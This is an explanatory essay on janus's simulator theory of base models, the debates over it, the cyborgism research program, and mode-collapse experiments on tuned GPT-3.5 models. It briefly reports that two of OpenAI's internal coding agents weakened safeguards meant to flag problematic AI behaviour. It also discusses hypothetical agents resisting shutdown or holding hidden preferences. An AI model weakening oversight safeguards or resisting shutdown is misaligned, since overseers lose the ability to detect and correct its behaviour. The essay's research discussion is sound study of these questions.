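# The base model in janus's simulator theory and in cyborgism

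## What a base model is and why janus called it a simulator

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of text, a token being a word or part of one. Its developers take a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Given "The dog chased the cat", the model learns to predict "dog" from "The", "chased" from "The dog", and so on. For each prediction, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

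The penalty for a prediction is its log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Suppose that a certain phrase in the training data continues with "mat" 70% of the time and with "floor" 30% of the time. A model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average loss of about 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives "mat" 99% and "floor" 1% has an average loss of about 1.39, because it is penalized heavily whenever "floor" comes next. Statisticians call a penalty a proper scoring rule if predicting the true probabilities minimizes the average penalty, as it does here.

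To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, repeating this as many times as the user likes. The starting text is called the prompt, and the result is called a rollout. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. At temperature 1, the program picks "mat" 70% of the time, as predicted. At 0.5, it picks "mat" about 84% of the time, and near zero it almost always picks the most likely token. A base model used this way continues whatever text it gets. A question in the prompt may lead to an answer, or to more questions if the text looks like the start of an exam paper.

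The chat models that most people know have had further training, called post-training. Developers train the base model on examples of instructions followed well, and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. The resulting model presents one helpful character, the assistant persona, in response to almost any prompt.

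The pseudonymous researcher janus came to the subject through long use of GPT-3, the base model that OpenAI released in 2020. Janus also built Loom, an interface for generating many continuations of a text and keeping them as a tree. On 2 September 2022, about three months before ChatGPT, janus published the essay *Simulators* on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The field had developed around the idea of an AI with a goal, but GPT-3 did not seem to have one. It could produce a character with a goal, and a few lines later a character with the opposite goal. *Simulators* proposes a vocabulary for describing this kind of model.

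### The rule and what it carries forward

In janus's usage, a simulator is a predictive model used to produce rollouts, seen as a fixed rule that extends a text one token at a time. A simulacrum (plural simulacra) is anything that appears in the rollout, such as a character, the room the character sits in, an argument, or a trial. Simulacra can share a scene, and they disappear when it ends, while the rule stays the same throughout.

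The essay's central comparison is with physics. The laws of physics have no aims, yet they govern animals that do. When a student gets an exam question wrong, we attribute the mistake to the student's knowledge of the course, even though the laws of physics moved the pen, because another student governed by the same laws can get the question right. In the same way, janus argues, a wrong answer from GPT-3 is the failure of one simulacrum, the one that this prompt happened to start, and another prompt may start a better one.

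That mattered in practice in 2022, when researchers were still judging GPT-3 by a handful of standard prompts. In one of janus's examples, presenting a list-sorting task as Python code raised the model's accuracy by 400%.

The comparison is imperfect. The student's knowledge is in the student's brain, which is part of the state that the laws act on. In a rollout, the state is at most some pages of text, so most of the knowledge has to come from the weights, which means from the rule. *Simulators* warns against carrying the point over naively, and janus later told a commenter that with GPT the rule is responsible for proportionally more. So "GPT-3 does not know this" can be a valid statement about the model if no prompt would bring the fact out. But the example of the two test-takers shows that one failed prompt is poor evidence for it.

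### From log-loss to agents with any goal

The argument that next-token training produces something like a law of physics, rather than something with aims of its own, is based on what the training rewards.

Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, so the model with the lowest possible loss has the same probabilities as the process that generated the data. As a model approaches that optimum, its rollouts become harder to tell from the data by any statistical test. janus compares this to working out the laws of physics from recorded trajectories. Someone with endless recordings from every starting point could count what followed what, but with fewer recordings they would have to find the regularities. A rule that captures those regularities will also cover situations nobody recorded.

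During this training, nobody samples the model's output and judges it. The text already exists, and the model's prediction for token 50 doesn't change token 51, so the model can't do better by steering the text towards passages that are easier to predict. In a generative adversarial network, by contrast, one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones, so the first is judged on its own output. janus mentions one trained on anime that always drew characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and leaving them out avoids mistakes. A next-token predictor can't leave them out, because it has to predict whatever is in the data. RLHF does sample and score a model's output, so this step of the argument applies only to base models.

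From these two steps janus concludes that a model whose objective is prediction can produce characters that pursue any goal, with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. janus calls this prediction orthogonality, after the older orthogonality thesis in AI theory, which is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A better predictor need not predict better agents, just as a good meteorologist need not predict good weather. Human text is full of people who are bad at getting what they want, and a model can predict an ambitious villain and, just as accurately, the oversight that ruins him. Text also contains many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, that aren't actions toward any goal.

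janus states in the summary and again in the notes that all of this depends on the model being "inner-aligned", meaning that it really learned the prediction objective. Training rewards accurate prediction, but a network could in principle learn a different objective that also produced accurate predictions during training, and then behave differently once circumstances changed. janus says that prediction orthogonality may fail if the model is not inner-aligned, and the essay lists how to test for inner alignment among the open problems. This concession is larger than its place in the text suggests, because the steps above describe only what training rewards. They support a conclusion about what a trained network is only if the network is inner-aligned, and the essay gives no direct evidence that GPT-3 was.

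### The names that did not fit

Researchers already had words for different kinds of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; and tools, which do a specific job. Most alignment theory was based on agents, which act to bring about a goal. janus considers each category and makes roughly the same objection, that GPT-3 can be made to behave like any of them but nobody trained it to be one.

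The agent picture does not fit GPT-3 because it treats the trained system and the thing that acts as one object. In GPT-3 they are separate, since the characters act and the network produces characters with incompatible goals. The oracle picture fails because an oracle is supposed to give true answers, while next-token training rewards predicting whatever the text would have said, including its mistakes. A model that always told the truth would be bad at predicting fiction and most social media. janus adds that the oracle picture badly misled engineers, who kept testing GPT-3 on single questions with single right answers and so overlooked what it could do when a problem unfolded over many steps of text. Likewise, only some text follows commands or serves as a tool, and GPT-3 had learned to continue the rest as well.

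Behaviour cloning, which means learning a skill by copying recordings of someone who has it, is a closer fit, and janus grants that GPT does this. But janus objects that the term suggests one demonstrator whose ability limits the model's, whereas GPT continues prompts describing people and situations that never occurred in its data. janus's main evidence that a predictor of many people could outdo each of them turned out to be wrong. *Simulators* cited the Decision Transformer, a model for control tasks, as reaching the best known results after training on random behaviour. A commenter who had run experiments with it replied that on random data it reached only 4% of the performance it reached with expert data, and janus accepted the correction.

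A view that was harder to dismiss came from the writer Gwern Branwen, who had remarked that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. That fits the way GPT shifts between characters. janus answers that this view adds an agent behind the characters, and that such an agent should show in GPT's behavior. An agent that valued correct prediction should, given the chance, make text easier to predict, improve itself and resist being switched off, but next-token training rewards none of these. Saying that GPT wants to play roles is then like saying that physics is an agent that cares about moving the planets correctly, since the agent adds nothing to the explanation. janus treated such an agent as a hypothesis for which no evidence had turned up, and noted after talking to Gwern that Gwern's own view was subtler.

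This argument seems to place the burden of proof correctly, but it does not rule out the role-player. The missing incentive shows only that next-token training did not particularly favor such an agent, so ruling it out still depends on the inner-alignment condition.

### Does the name describe how the model works?

The sharpest criticism came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and called the core thesis of *Simulators* wrong in a review posted beneath it. For Habryka, simulating a system means working out how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that change repeatedly until the moment of interest. He doubted that GPT predicts text this way. His best example is a hash followed by its plaintext. A hash function scrambles a text into a short code that nobody can practically reverse. The person who put the pair online started with the plaintext and computed the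 hash from it, but posted the hash first. A model that replayed the writer's steps in the order of the text would have to reverse the hash to produce the plaintext.

Habryka was drawing on Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting all the text on the internet. That text includes a list of large numbers, each the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Writing the list requires only multiplication, but predicting the primes requires factoring each number. Similarly, predicting which mistake a person will make is harder than making it, and the model has to predict on the fly a rap verse that someone may have spent an hour writing. Yudkowsky concludes that the task is harder than being the human who wrote the text, that it would be surprising if GPTs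 came to think as humans do, and that they are neither imitators nor simulators.

Yudkowsky's point about difficulty doesn't count against janus, who had already written that something able to predict everyone is more formidable than anyone it predicts. Yudkowsky gives that claim the support that the Decision Transformer could not. But his conclusion about what GPTs *are* goes further than his examples. One reader of his post called it a motte-and-bailey, a bold claim defended by retreating to a modest one, because the examples show that the training task is prediction, while the title says that the trained system is a predictor. Scott Alexander has since made the general version of this complaint in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026).

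Habryka's doubt about the mechanism remains, and Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, gave the most useful reply to it. Steiner wrote that "GPT is a simulator" can be understood in two ways. On the correct reading, the simulated world is the text. Its state is the text so far, and the network supplies the rule for getting to the next state, but the reading leaves open how the network computes that rule. On the mistaken reading, the network contains a representation of the Earth, moves it forward in time and reads off the next word. The hash is not a counterexample to the correct reading, which doesn't require the model to retrace the writer's steps.

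Habryka answered that the word had now become too broad. Almost any system that feeds its output back into itself would count, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which plays positions forward to choose a move. Steiner replied that one cannot give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and have it carry on as Carlsen would. AlphaZero behaves differently from a base model because their loss functions differ. Its training rewards winning moves and removes other variation, while a model trained to match a distribution keeps the variety in it, so the starting text can select a style of play, a person, or a level of ignorance.

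Steiner also conceded that the simulator picture is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction, though it expresses the relevant ideas in fewer words. In *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, doubted that it was useful even as shorthand. Barnes thought people would do better to ask what exactly is in the training data, and expected long unattended rollouts to drift away from anything resembling that data as errors accumulated.

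Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, turned the claim into a testable rule for predicting what a base model will write. The rule is to work out which real-world process most probably produced the text so far, then ask what that process would write next. The rule is not literally correct. If the text so far is the product of two large primes, the real-world process would list the primes next, but the model will fail to factor the number. Shah still considered the rule a good first approximation, and one he would use. Habryka objected that language models know more than any living person, so no real-world process matches them. Shah replied that his rule was only for base models, which do struggle to combine knowledge that no single writer would combine. His example was a rap about the benefits of blood donation that is also careful with evidence. To get one, the user has to write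 a prompt that resembles the rare setting in which someone would write such a rap.

By the end, the two nearly agreed. Habryka said that this reading made more sense to him, and that he objected to inferences he had seen others draw, such as that base models could have no awareness of their situation, that they could never outdo humans at a task, or that scaling them up carried no risk because the simulations would merely become more faithful. Shah agreed that many people took the idea too far. janus later said the essay's claims were mostly obvious and uncontroversial. That slightly understates the original, which describes training as an incentive to "reverse-engineer" the physics of the data. A reader could reasonably take this as a claim about what goes on inside the network. The simulator account held up well in the exchange as a description of how a base model's output depends on its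 prompt, but it offers no evidence about the network's internal workings.

### Planning ahead, and text that comes back

Two further objections concern the step in janus's argument that says training never rewards a model for the effects of its output. janus had linked this to myopia, which means caring only about the immediate prediction. Habryka had also called the training objective highly myopic, and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, corrected him. GPT is a transformer, a kind of network that can use results computed at earlier tokens when it processes later ones. When the model mispredicts token 50, the correction therefore also affects the computation at token 3. Training shapes early computation to be useful later, which sometimes makes the immediate prediction slightly worse. janus had acknowledged this in a footnote.

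*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023), a post that appeared under janus's account although it thanks janus as a reviewer, gives the example of a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" and starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The post also reports informal experiments with transformers altered so that errors on later tokens could not shape earlier computation. The change hurt performance little at 117 million parameters (individual weights) and more as the models grew towards 1.5 billion. Wu, Morris and Levine ran a more formal version of this test in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024). They found clear preparation for later tokens in an artificial task. In ordinary language modelling, the features useful for the current token were mostly useful for later ones too, but preparation specifically for later tokens increased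 with scale.

So Turner is right, and probably more right about large models than about small ones, but this weakens janus's argument only slightly. The argument depends on the model being unable to gain by changing the text, and the training text is fixed however far ahead the network computes. The myopia post calls this being consequence-blind, and treats it as separate from optimizing only for the next token.

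Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) object to this in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. They point out that people paste a model's output into web pages, act on its plans and pick up its turns of phrase, and the next model trains on the result. Suppose a model finds a very good way to explain some formula. Students learn it in chats and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model contains the same computation, training will now reinforce it, because the world has come to match the prediction. The model doesn't have to want anything for this to happen. Kulveit and Hadshar borrow the term active inference from neuroscience, where it names the theory that a brain reduces its prediction errors both by revising its picture of the world and by acting to make the world fit that picture. A pure simulator only revises its picture, and they argue that this is unstable once its outputs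 return as inputs.

janus agreed with the translation into these terms and said that the two pictures had since merged. How strong the effect is remains unclear. Kulveit and Hadshar label their predictions speculative and measure nothing, and Kulveit (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, grants that language models at that time lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. Within a single round of next-token training janus's premise still holds, since the text is fixed before the round begins. Across generations of models it does not, and each new training set that takes in more machine-written text weakens it further. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) goes a step beyond that and treats a model's tokens, together with what software does in response to them, as actions that close the loop while the model is running.

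## Writing with a base model by branching and choosing

A base model given the same prompt twice will usually write two different things, and one may be much better than the other. Loom began as janus's way of dealing with this, as janus explains in an appendix to *Cyborgism* (Nicholas Kees and janus, 2023).

In the summer of 2020 the public could use GPT-3 only through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model narrates and the player responds. janus dropped the game's format, let the model write mostly uninterrupted, and spent hours a day on long improvised fictions. For the first month or two they were chaotic, and a historical scene would slide into science fiction or horror. The stories kept some coherence, partly because janus retried, cut short or edited any continuation that damaged it.

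GPT-3's first attempt was typically much worse than what it could produce with enough retries, and often several attempts were worth continuing. But each retry took about 15 seconds, and AI Dungeon had no way to keep alternatives. janus saved them in linked documents, then in a tree on a canvas app, and finally wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. The writing then improved so much that janus almost believed AI Dungeon had switched to a stronger model, although it had not. In one story from this period, a character mentioned a "Loom of Time", and when janus steered another character to ask about it, a later branch produced the Loom's operating manual. janus built the real Loom after getting direct access to GPT-3.

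### One cycle

The user starts with a prompt and asks for N continuations. Loom shows them together and saves them all as branches of a tree. The user reads them, picks one, edits it if necessary, and asks for N more, usually after no more than a paragraph of new text. The user can go back to any of the rejected branches.

janus calls this manual iterative rejection sampling. N isn't fixed in advance, because janus keeps generating until something is good enough. It has ranged from under 5 on average to upwards of 100, depending on the situation. janus's largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch to about 300, so the model wrote roughly 33 pages for every page on that branch. janus typed little of this, often only half a sentence or a single word.

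Selection can improve the writing this much without changing the model because each chosen paragraph becomes part of the prompt for the next. Suppose, for illustration, that one continuation in ten is good and that each paragraph is an independent draw. Someone who generated ten-paragraph passages whole would need about ten billion of them to get one that was good throughout, while choosing paragraph by paragraph would take about a hundred paragraphs, ten for each one kept. In practice the draws aren't independent. Good text in the prompt makes more good text likely, which helps the person choosing, but mistakes also carry forward, which is a reason to remove them early.

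Information theory gives a rough measure of this steering. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 16 continuations supplies at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and less if some of them are near-copies of each other. Going from 16 continuations to 32 doubles the reading but adds at most one bit. Two successive choices among 16 supply up to 8 bits, as much as one choice among 256, for an eighth of the reading, so branching again soon is more efficient than generating a huge batch. Typing can take even less effort, since a word to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand supplies about 10 bits. This may be why janus got so much control from single words.

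*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a guide for newcomers by ukc10014, Jozdien and Nicholas Kees, gives the settings that one group arrived at. They asked for 5 to 10 continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than 3 a few levels down. They found that temperatures between 0.5 and just above 1 worked best, and that most text above 1.5 was gibberish. They also point out that many short continuations took much more processing than a few long ones, because at the time every request made the model process the whole text again. The bits don't measure this extra processing.

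The method suits stories better than scientific papers. In a story, an odd turn can seem intentional, and the model carries on from it. In a scientific paper, one false claim makes the text resemble a bad paper, and the model then continues it as one. A published example of the method is *language ex machina*, an essay in which most of the links don't work. The base model code-davinci-002 wrote it from little more than the heading "Natural Language as Executable Code", while a person chose among the continuations on Loom and made occasional small edits.

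### Two kinds of branching

janus borrows a word from physics and calls the tree of continuations a multiverse. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, develop the same picture and argue that it also describes how people imagine, read and write fiction. They distinguish two kinds of multiplicity in a text.

A base model's continuations of the same prompt can differ for two reasons. One is that a single present has several possible futures. A woman who comes home may call her sister or go straight to bed. The other is that a text leaves most of its present unsettled. If the prompt is only "The door was open when she got home", the woman may be a burglary victim or someone whose husband has come back early, and the sentence may belong to a thriller or a grammar exercise. When the user picks a continuation in which the husband calls from the kitchen, the choice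 settles both what happens next and what was already true when she got home. So a person can steer a base model towards a kind of author or a state of the world without describing it in the prompt.

Reynolds and McDonell also consider where a program should branch if it grows the tree automatically. Branching at fixed intervals wastes effort, because some positions have only one sensible next token and others have many. Adaptive branching uses the model's probabilities to choose where to branch. In a simple version, the program takes the possible next tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and opens a branch for each.

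Suppose, for example, that the threshold is 0.9. After "Once upon a", the model might give "time" a probability of 0.99. That token passes the threshold alone, so the program opens one branch. At another point in the text, the four most likely tokens might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first two total only 0.8, but the third brings the total to 0.95, so the program opens three branches and drops the fourth token.

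Ten positions in a row with three branches each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, branches, so someone still has to prune. The program drops 5% of the probability at each position, so after twenty such positions the tree contains only about 36% of what ordinary sampling would have produced. The missing part includes most of the surprises, which are much of what janus wanted from a base model.

### From a way of writing to a research program

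*Cyborgism* proposed using this practice to speed up alignment research. Connor Leahy, of the AI safety company Conjecture, coined the word. Kees wrote the main text, and janus wrote the closing testimony. They use "cyborg" to mean a person and a base model working together, with only the person steering.

Kees was responding to an OpenAI plan that relied on automated research assistants. He starts his argument from the reasons GPT-3 would make a bad one. It has no stable goal, its text wanders, and it loses track of what a long document is about. It can't tell what day it is unless the prompt includes the date, and the quality of its output varies widely.

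Kees thinks most of these stop being faults when a person does the steering. Because the text diverges easily, a small edit can take it in a new direction, whereas an agent with preferences would tend to pull it back. Because the model has a short horizon, it approaches each problem fresh from whatever is in the prompt, while a person who has been stuck for a week can't forget what they have already tried. High variance matters less because a person on Loom can throw away the worst answers and keep the best, whereas a company selling a chatbot has to worry about the worst ones. A model that writes something excellent one time in ten and rubbish otherwise would make a terrible product, but a user choosing from 16 continuations would have at least one excellent option about 81% of the time.

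The case against building research agents comes from the same list of faults. To take over a researcher's work, an AI would have to hold a goal, keep track of a long project, know its situation and work reliably, and it would need the same abilities to take control away from people. Kees concludes that fixing each fault brings a dangerous agent closer, and that there would be little time left to use assistants once they became really useful. He extends this argument to systems that only answer questions or carry out orders, since doing either well takes most of the same abilities. An agent may also have hidden preferences, which would influence the research it was helping with.

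This is a reasonable account of the risk, but it depends on models that can become more useful without becoming more like agents, and Kees admits that such models are hard to imagine. He compares the problem to aiming a missile. Better fins and sights help up to a point, and after that the obvious improvement is to let the missile steer itself. He also expects a constant temptation to record people's choices and train a model to make them. A Loom tree already records these choices, since it shows which continuation a person took and which ones they left. The temptation was part of the proposal from the start, since janus's list of promising next steps includes training models on interaction data and human feedback.

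### Who is steering, and how fast

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that nobody knows how to tell whether a person who becomes part of a cyborg is still in control of it. He considered this the most fundamental objection. Control might lie with the person, with the machine, or somewhere in between, and Krueger thought only the first was likely to be safe enough. One reply was that the danger lies more in a new goal that neither had alone than in a struggle between the two. Another was that the question was valid and that answering it was central to the program.

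A rough calculation makes Krueger's worry more concrete. Suppose that a paragraph has 100 tokens and that the model's uncertainty averages 2 bits per token. Specifying the paragraph then takes about 200 bits, and choosing among 16 candidates supplies at most 4 of them. Most of the rest comes from chance, which no one is steering. But the model's probabilities determine which 16 paragraphs appear, and if all of them share a bias, the person can't select against it and may not notice it. Over many paragraphs, the effects of both the person's choices and the model's bias accumulate. "The human is the only one steering" is therefore true only if the model's biases don't combine to favor any particular outcome. Kees believed this of base models for the reasons given in *Simulators*, so his belief depends on the same unproven condition about what training produces.

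The model can also affect the person writing with it. One commenter who had kept branches in a version-control system described losing the boundary between their own thoughts and the generated text, and being hurt by things the characters wrote. janus was familiar with this experience and had designed interfaces to encourage it, but replied that seeing many continuations at once weakens their emotional force, because each looks like one arbitrary possibility among many. This may keep someone from taking a particular sentence too seriously, but it is less clear that it helps with a slant that all the branches share.

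Another objection was that cyborgism couldn't speed up research much. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much faster a job can get when only part of it speeds up. If a model instantly does a fraction p of the work, the whole job goes at most 1/(1 − p) times faster, which is twice as fast for half the work and ten times as fast for 90%. In cyborgism the person has to read and choose everything, so the fraction can't get very high. At two minutes a page, reading all of janus's 10,000-page tree would take about 333 hours. The commenter who raised this objection expected agents to win for that reason, and would have been very surprised if cyborgism sped up research by even 50%. *The Compleat Cybornaut* grants that the human part may become a bottleneck. Kees could answer that he wanted kinds of thinking that people can't do alone, which a speed-up factor doesn't measure,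 though he had only anecdotes to show that they existed.

Kees was most worried about dual use, meaning that tools that help alignment researchers think would also help people making AI more powerful. He suggested avoiding public demonstrations and tools that work without setup, and restricting access if that wasn't enough. He also saw that these barriers would probably become less effective as the tools improved. He left open the option of shutting the project down.

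The evidence that this method helped alignment research was thin, as janus acknowledged. janus said GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for that research because it was too weak, and that it had not helped much with writing *Simulators* either. janus did claim an indirect benefit from knowing the models better than other people did. The example given is that janus wrote in 2020 about why GPT-3 does better when it reasons in steps, about two years before this became widely known. This supports long, close use of base models as a way to study them, but it is little evidence about whether a cyborg would make faster progress on anything else.

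### The program after 2023

In 2023, AI Safety Camp and SERI MATS, two training programs for safety researchers, both included work on cyborgism. The camp team preferred base models, but tuned models reasoned better, so the team explored with code-davinci-002 and then refined the results with a tuned GPT-4. Several versions of Loom existed by then. Conjecture owned one called Bonsai, and newcomers could get either an older Python version, which was hard to use, or Worldspider, a code editor extension. *The Compleat Cybornaut* already predicted that developers might release fewer of their best models in base form, and described cyborgism as a practice or attitude that could outlast base models.

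Later work moved away from the tree. *Pantheon Interface* (2024), by Nicholas Kees and Sofia Vanhanen, presents a tool in which the person does the thinking, typing out thoughts one at a time, while AI characters called daemons read along and offer questions and comments. In mid-2026 LessWrong's *Cyborgism* page was still a stub, though people were adding new posts to it, several of them on interfaces and human judgment. The program seems to have dispersed into projects like these without clearly succeeding or formally ending.

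AI companies built the research agents that Kees had argued against. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures what they do inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run and serve models. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could explain part of the rise.

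These results count against cyborgism as a forecast of what would be practical. Kees had said it was hard to get GPT to do an agent's work, but developers did it. Amdahl's law also favors agents, since a person who hands over four hours of work doesn't have to read every paragraph along the way. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Some of the old division of labor remains. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They also said, however, that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

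Kees's warning about danger has held up better. He expected useful research agents to speed up AI development in general, and the evaluator METR found signs of this at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR measured the company's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, though this was not a controlled experiment. The worry about steering also has a recent example. EconoTimes reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. This doesn't show that the agents had hidden preferences of the kind Kees feared, but a person approving each paragraph would have had a chance to reject that sort of step.

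## Why janus preferred code-davinci-002 to tuned models

In the testimony that closes *Cyborgism*, janus reports using base models such as davinci and code-davinci-002 almost exclusively, and gives two reasons. First, steering on Loom means selecting among continuations, so they need to differ from each other. Second, tuned models assume a certain situation, usually a user asking and an assistant answering, and most of what janus wanted fell outside it. janus used base models to invent comment sections for draft posts, argue with simulated alignment researchers, and play out futures shaped by AI. On another forum, janus recommended code-davinci-002 to people who wanted uncensored and creative output, but warned that they would have to be more inventive in prompting it and choosing from its output.

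Variety matters because choosing among continuations supplies less information when many of them are identical. If a model gives 99% probability to its most likely token at every step, about 60% of its 50-token continuations will be identical (0.99⁵⁰). Of 16 continuations, about ten would be the same, so choosing among them would supply far less than the 4 bits that 16 distinct ones allow. In 2022 janus found a tuned model that often behaved much like this.

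### Four models with similar names

OpenAI's names for its models hid how they were related. It once published an index for researchers that explained them, but later took it down. Machida (2023), in *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, asked about the names on a Microsoft forum, and a Microsoft moderator replied with the relevant lines of the index. Together with OpenAI's notes on training methods, they give this picture:

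| Model | Kind | How OpenAI made it |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | base | the largest of the original GPT-3 models |
| code-davinci-002 | base | next-token training on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021 |
| text-davinci-002 | tuned | code-davinci-002 plus fine-tuning on human demonstrations and top-rated model samples |
| text-davinci-003 | tuned | an improvement on text-davinci-002, with RLHF |

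Despite its name, code-davinci-002 was a general base model that could write essays and fiction as well as programs. It was also the first of the GPT-3.5 series, a name OpenAI had not used publicly before the index appeared. Until then, outsiders generally thought text-davinci-002 was a tuned version of davinci.

### The experiments of 2022

janus published the findings in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). Mode collapse is a tuned model's strong bias towards a few particular completions where the base model spreads its predictions widely. The post mostly compares text-davinci-002 with davinci on the same prompts.

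When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied nearly the same way every time, saying that there is no one answer. It gave most tokens a very high probability, often above 99%, while davinci's replies varied widely. janus first guessed that the tuning data had contained many tactful answers to controversial questions and that the model was reusing the pattern. But text-davinci-002 was also repetitive when writing a story in the style of the message board 4chan, narrated by a lawyer whom Google's chatbot LaMDA had hired. The lawyer kept walking out almost as soon as the story began. Such stories were probably not in the tuning data, so janus concluded that tuning had narrowed the model's output even for kinds of text it wasn't tuned on.

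janus also asked the models for a random integer between 0 and 100, a test with a clearer right answer. The base model davinci gave fairly even probabilities, leaning slightly towards 42, but text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Rewording the prompt often changed the favorite, usually to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%. People also choose numbers unevenly, so a model predicting a person's answer should not give every number the same probability. To avoid this problem, janus tried prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 preferred the highest number. When the prompt looked like a session with a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 gave a fairly even spread and did better than davinci, though not as well as code-davinci-002.

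Some readers suggested that tuning had only lowered the effective temperature, so raising it should restore the variety. At a temperature of 1.4, janus saw little change. At 1.9, the text soon broke down into nonsense, but it stayed close to the usual answer until then.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the favorite token has 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and ten thousand nonsensical tokens share the last 0.01%. At temperature 1.4, the favorite still has about 92%. At 1.9 it falls to 53%, while the nonsensical tokens have 33% and the sensible alternatives only 14%. One nonsensical token can disrupt everything after it, so the text becomes incoherent before many sensible alternatives are sampled.

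janus also altered replies partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. After a small change to the opening sentence, the reply still ended by leaving the matter to each individual. janus then inserted a claim that people who believe in bugs "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model accommodated this and went on to finish with exactly the same last sentence as before. One of the later alterations did get it to say that bugs are probably real, again with high confidence. janus called such endings attractors, a term for states that a system returns to after a disturbance, and had not found matching ones in the base model even at low temperature.

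This is a serious problem for someone working on Loom, because when they edit a sentence to take the text in a new direction, it drifts back. But the experiments are striking cases, not a survey. janus noted that some prompts produced varied output from text-davinci-002, that questions and instructions were especially likely to cause collapse, and that a few well-chosen examples in the prompt could sometimes prevent it.

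### The wrong cause and the wrong parent

In the post's original title, janus blamed RLHF. In November 2022 janus learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way, changed the title and apologized for spreading the mistake. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict chosen examples, in this case human-written demonstrations and model samples that raters had given 7 out of 7.

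The correction did not entirely rule out RLHF as a cause of the collapse. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. If some of those models had been through RLHF, fine-tuning on their samples could have copied a collapse that began in them. janus also had two examples from models that OpenAI had certainly trained against a learned reward. One wrote summaries in a single rigid template that included typos. The other, trained to produce positive sentiment, ended every story at a wedding party. OpenAI had trained both models much further than it would for a product.

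janus had also compared text-davinci-002 with the wrong base model, since its parent was code-davinci-002 and not davinci. In principle the difference could have come from the parent's extra training on code. A footnote to the post makes this unlikely for the random numbers, where code-davinci-002's predictions were typically very similar to davinci's and had no apparent relation to text-davinci-002's. So the result survives for the numbers. For the question about bugs and the lawyer's story, janus reported no comparison with the parent.

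In March 2023 researchers at Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, ran a follow-up on all three related models. They too began with davinci and added code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out the mistake. They measured entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify the model's choice, which is about 6.7 for a perfectly even choice among the integers from 0 to 100. The preference for 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had in fact trained with RLHF. Across four prompts, two of them from janus's post, the base model's answers were not consistently the most varied. The researchers did agree that fine-tuning seemed to have caused text-davinci-002's collapse on janus's two prompts.

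Their explanation was that RLHF usually reduces a model's reward as its probabilities move away from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. But ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They offered this explanation tentatively, since OpenAI had published few details.

The follow-up is good evidence against blaming RLHF in particular, but weaker evidence that tuned models are as varied as base models. Its two new prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 kept its variety in a Python session. The researchers also tried rewording the prompts as questions, though, and early attempts produced no collapse. They reran the lawyer's story on davinci too, and the lawyer left in six of ten completions. But they sampled at temperature 0.3, where a token twice as likely as its rival becomes ten times as likely, so even a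 base model would tend to repeat itself.

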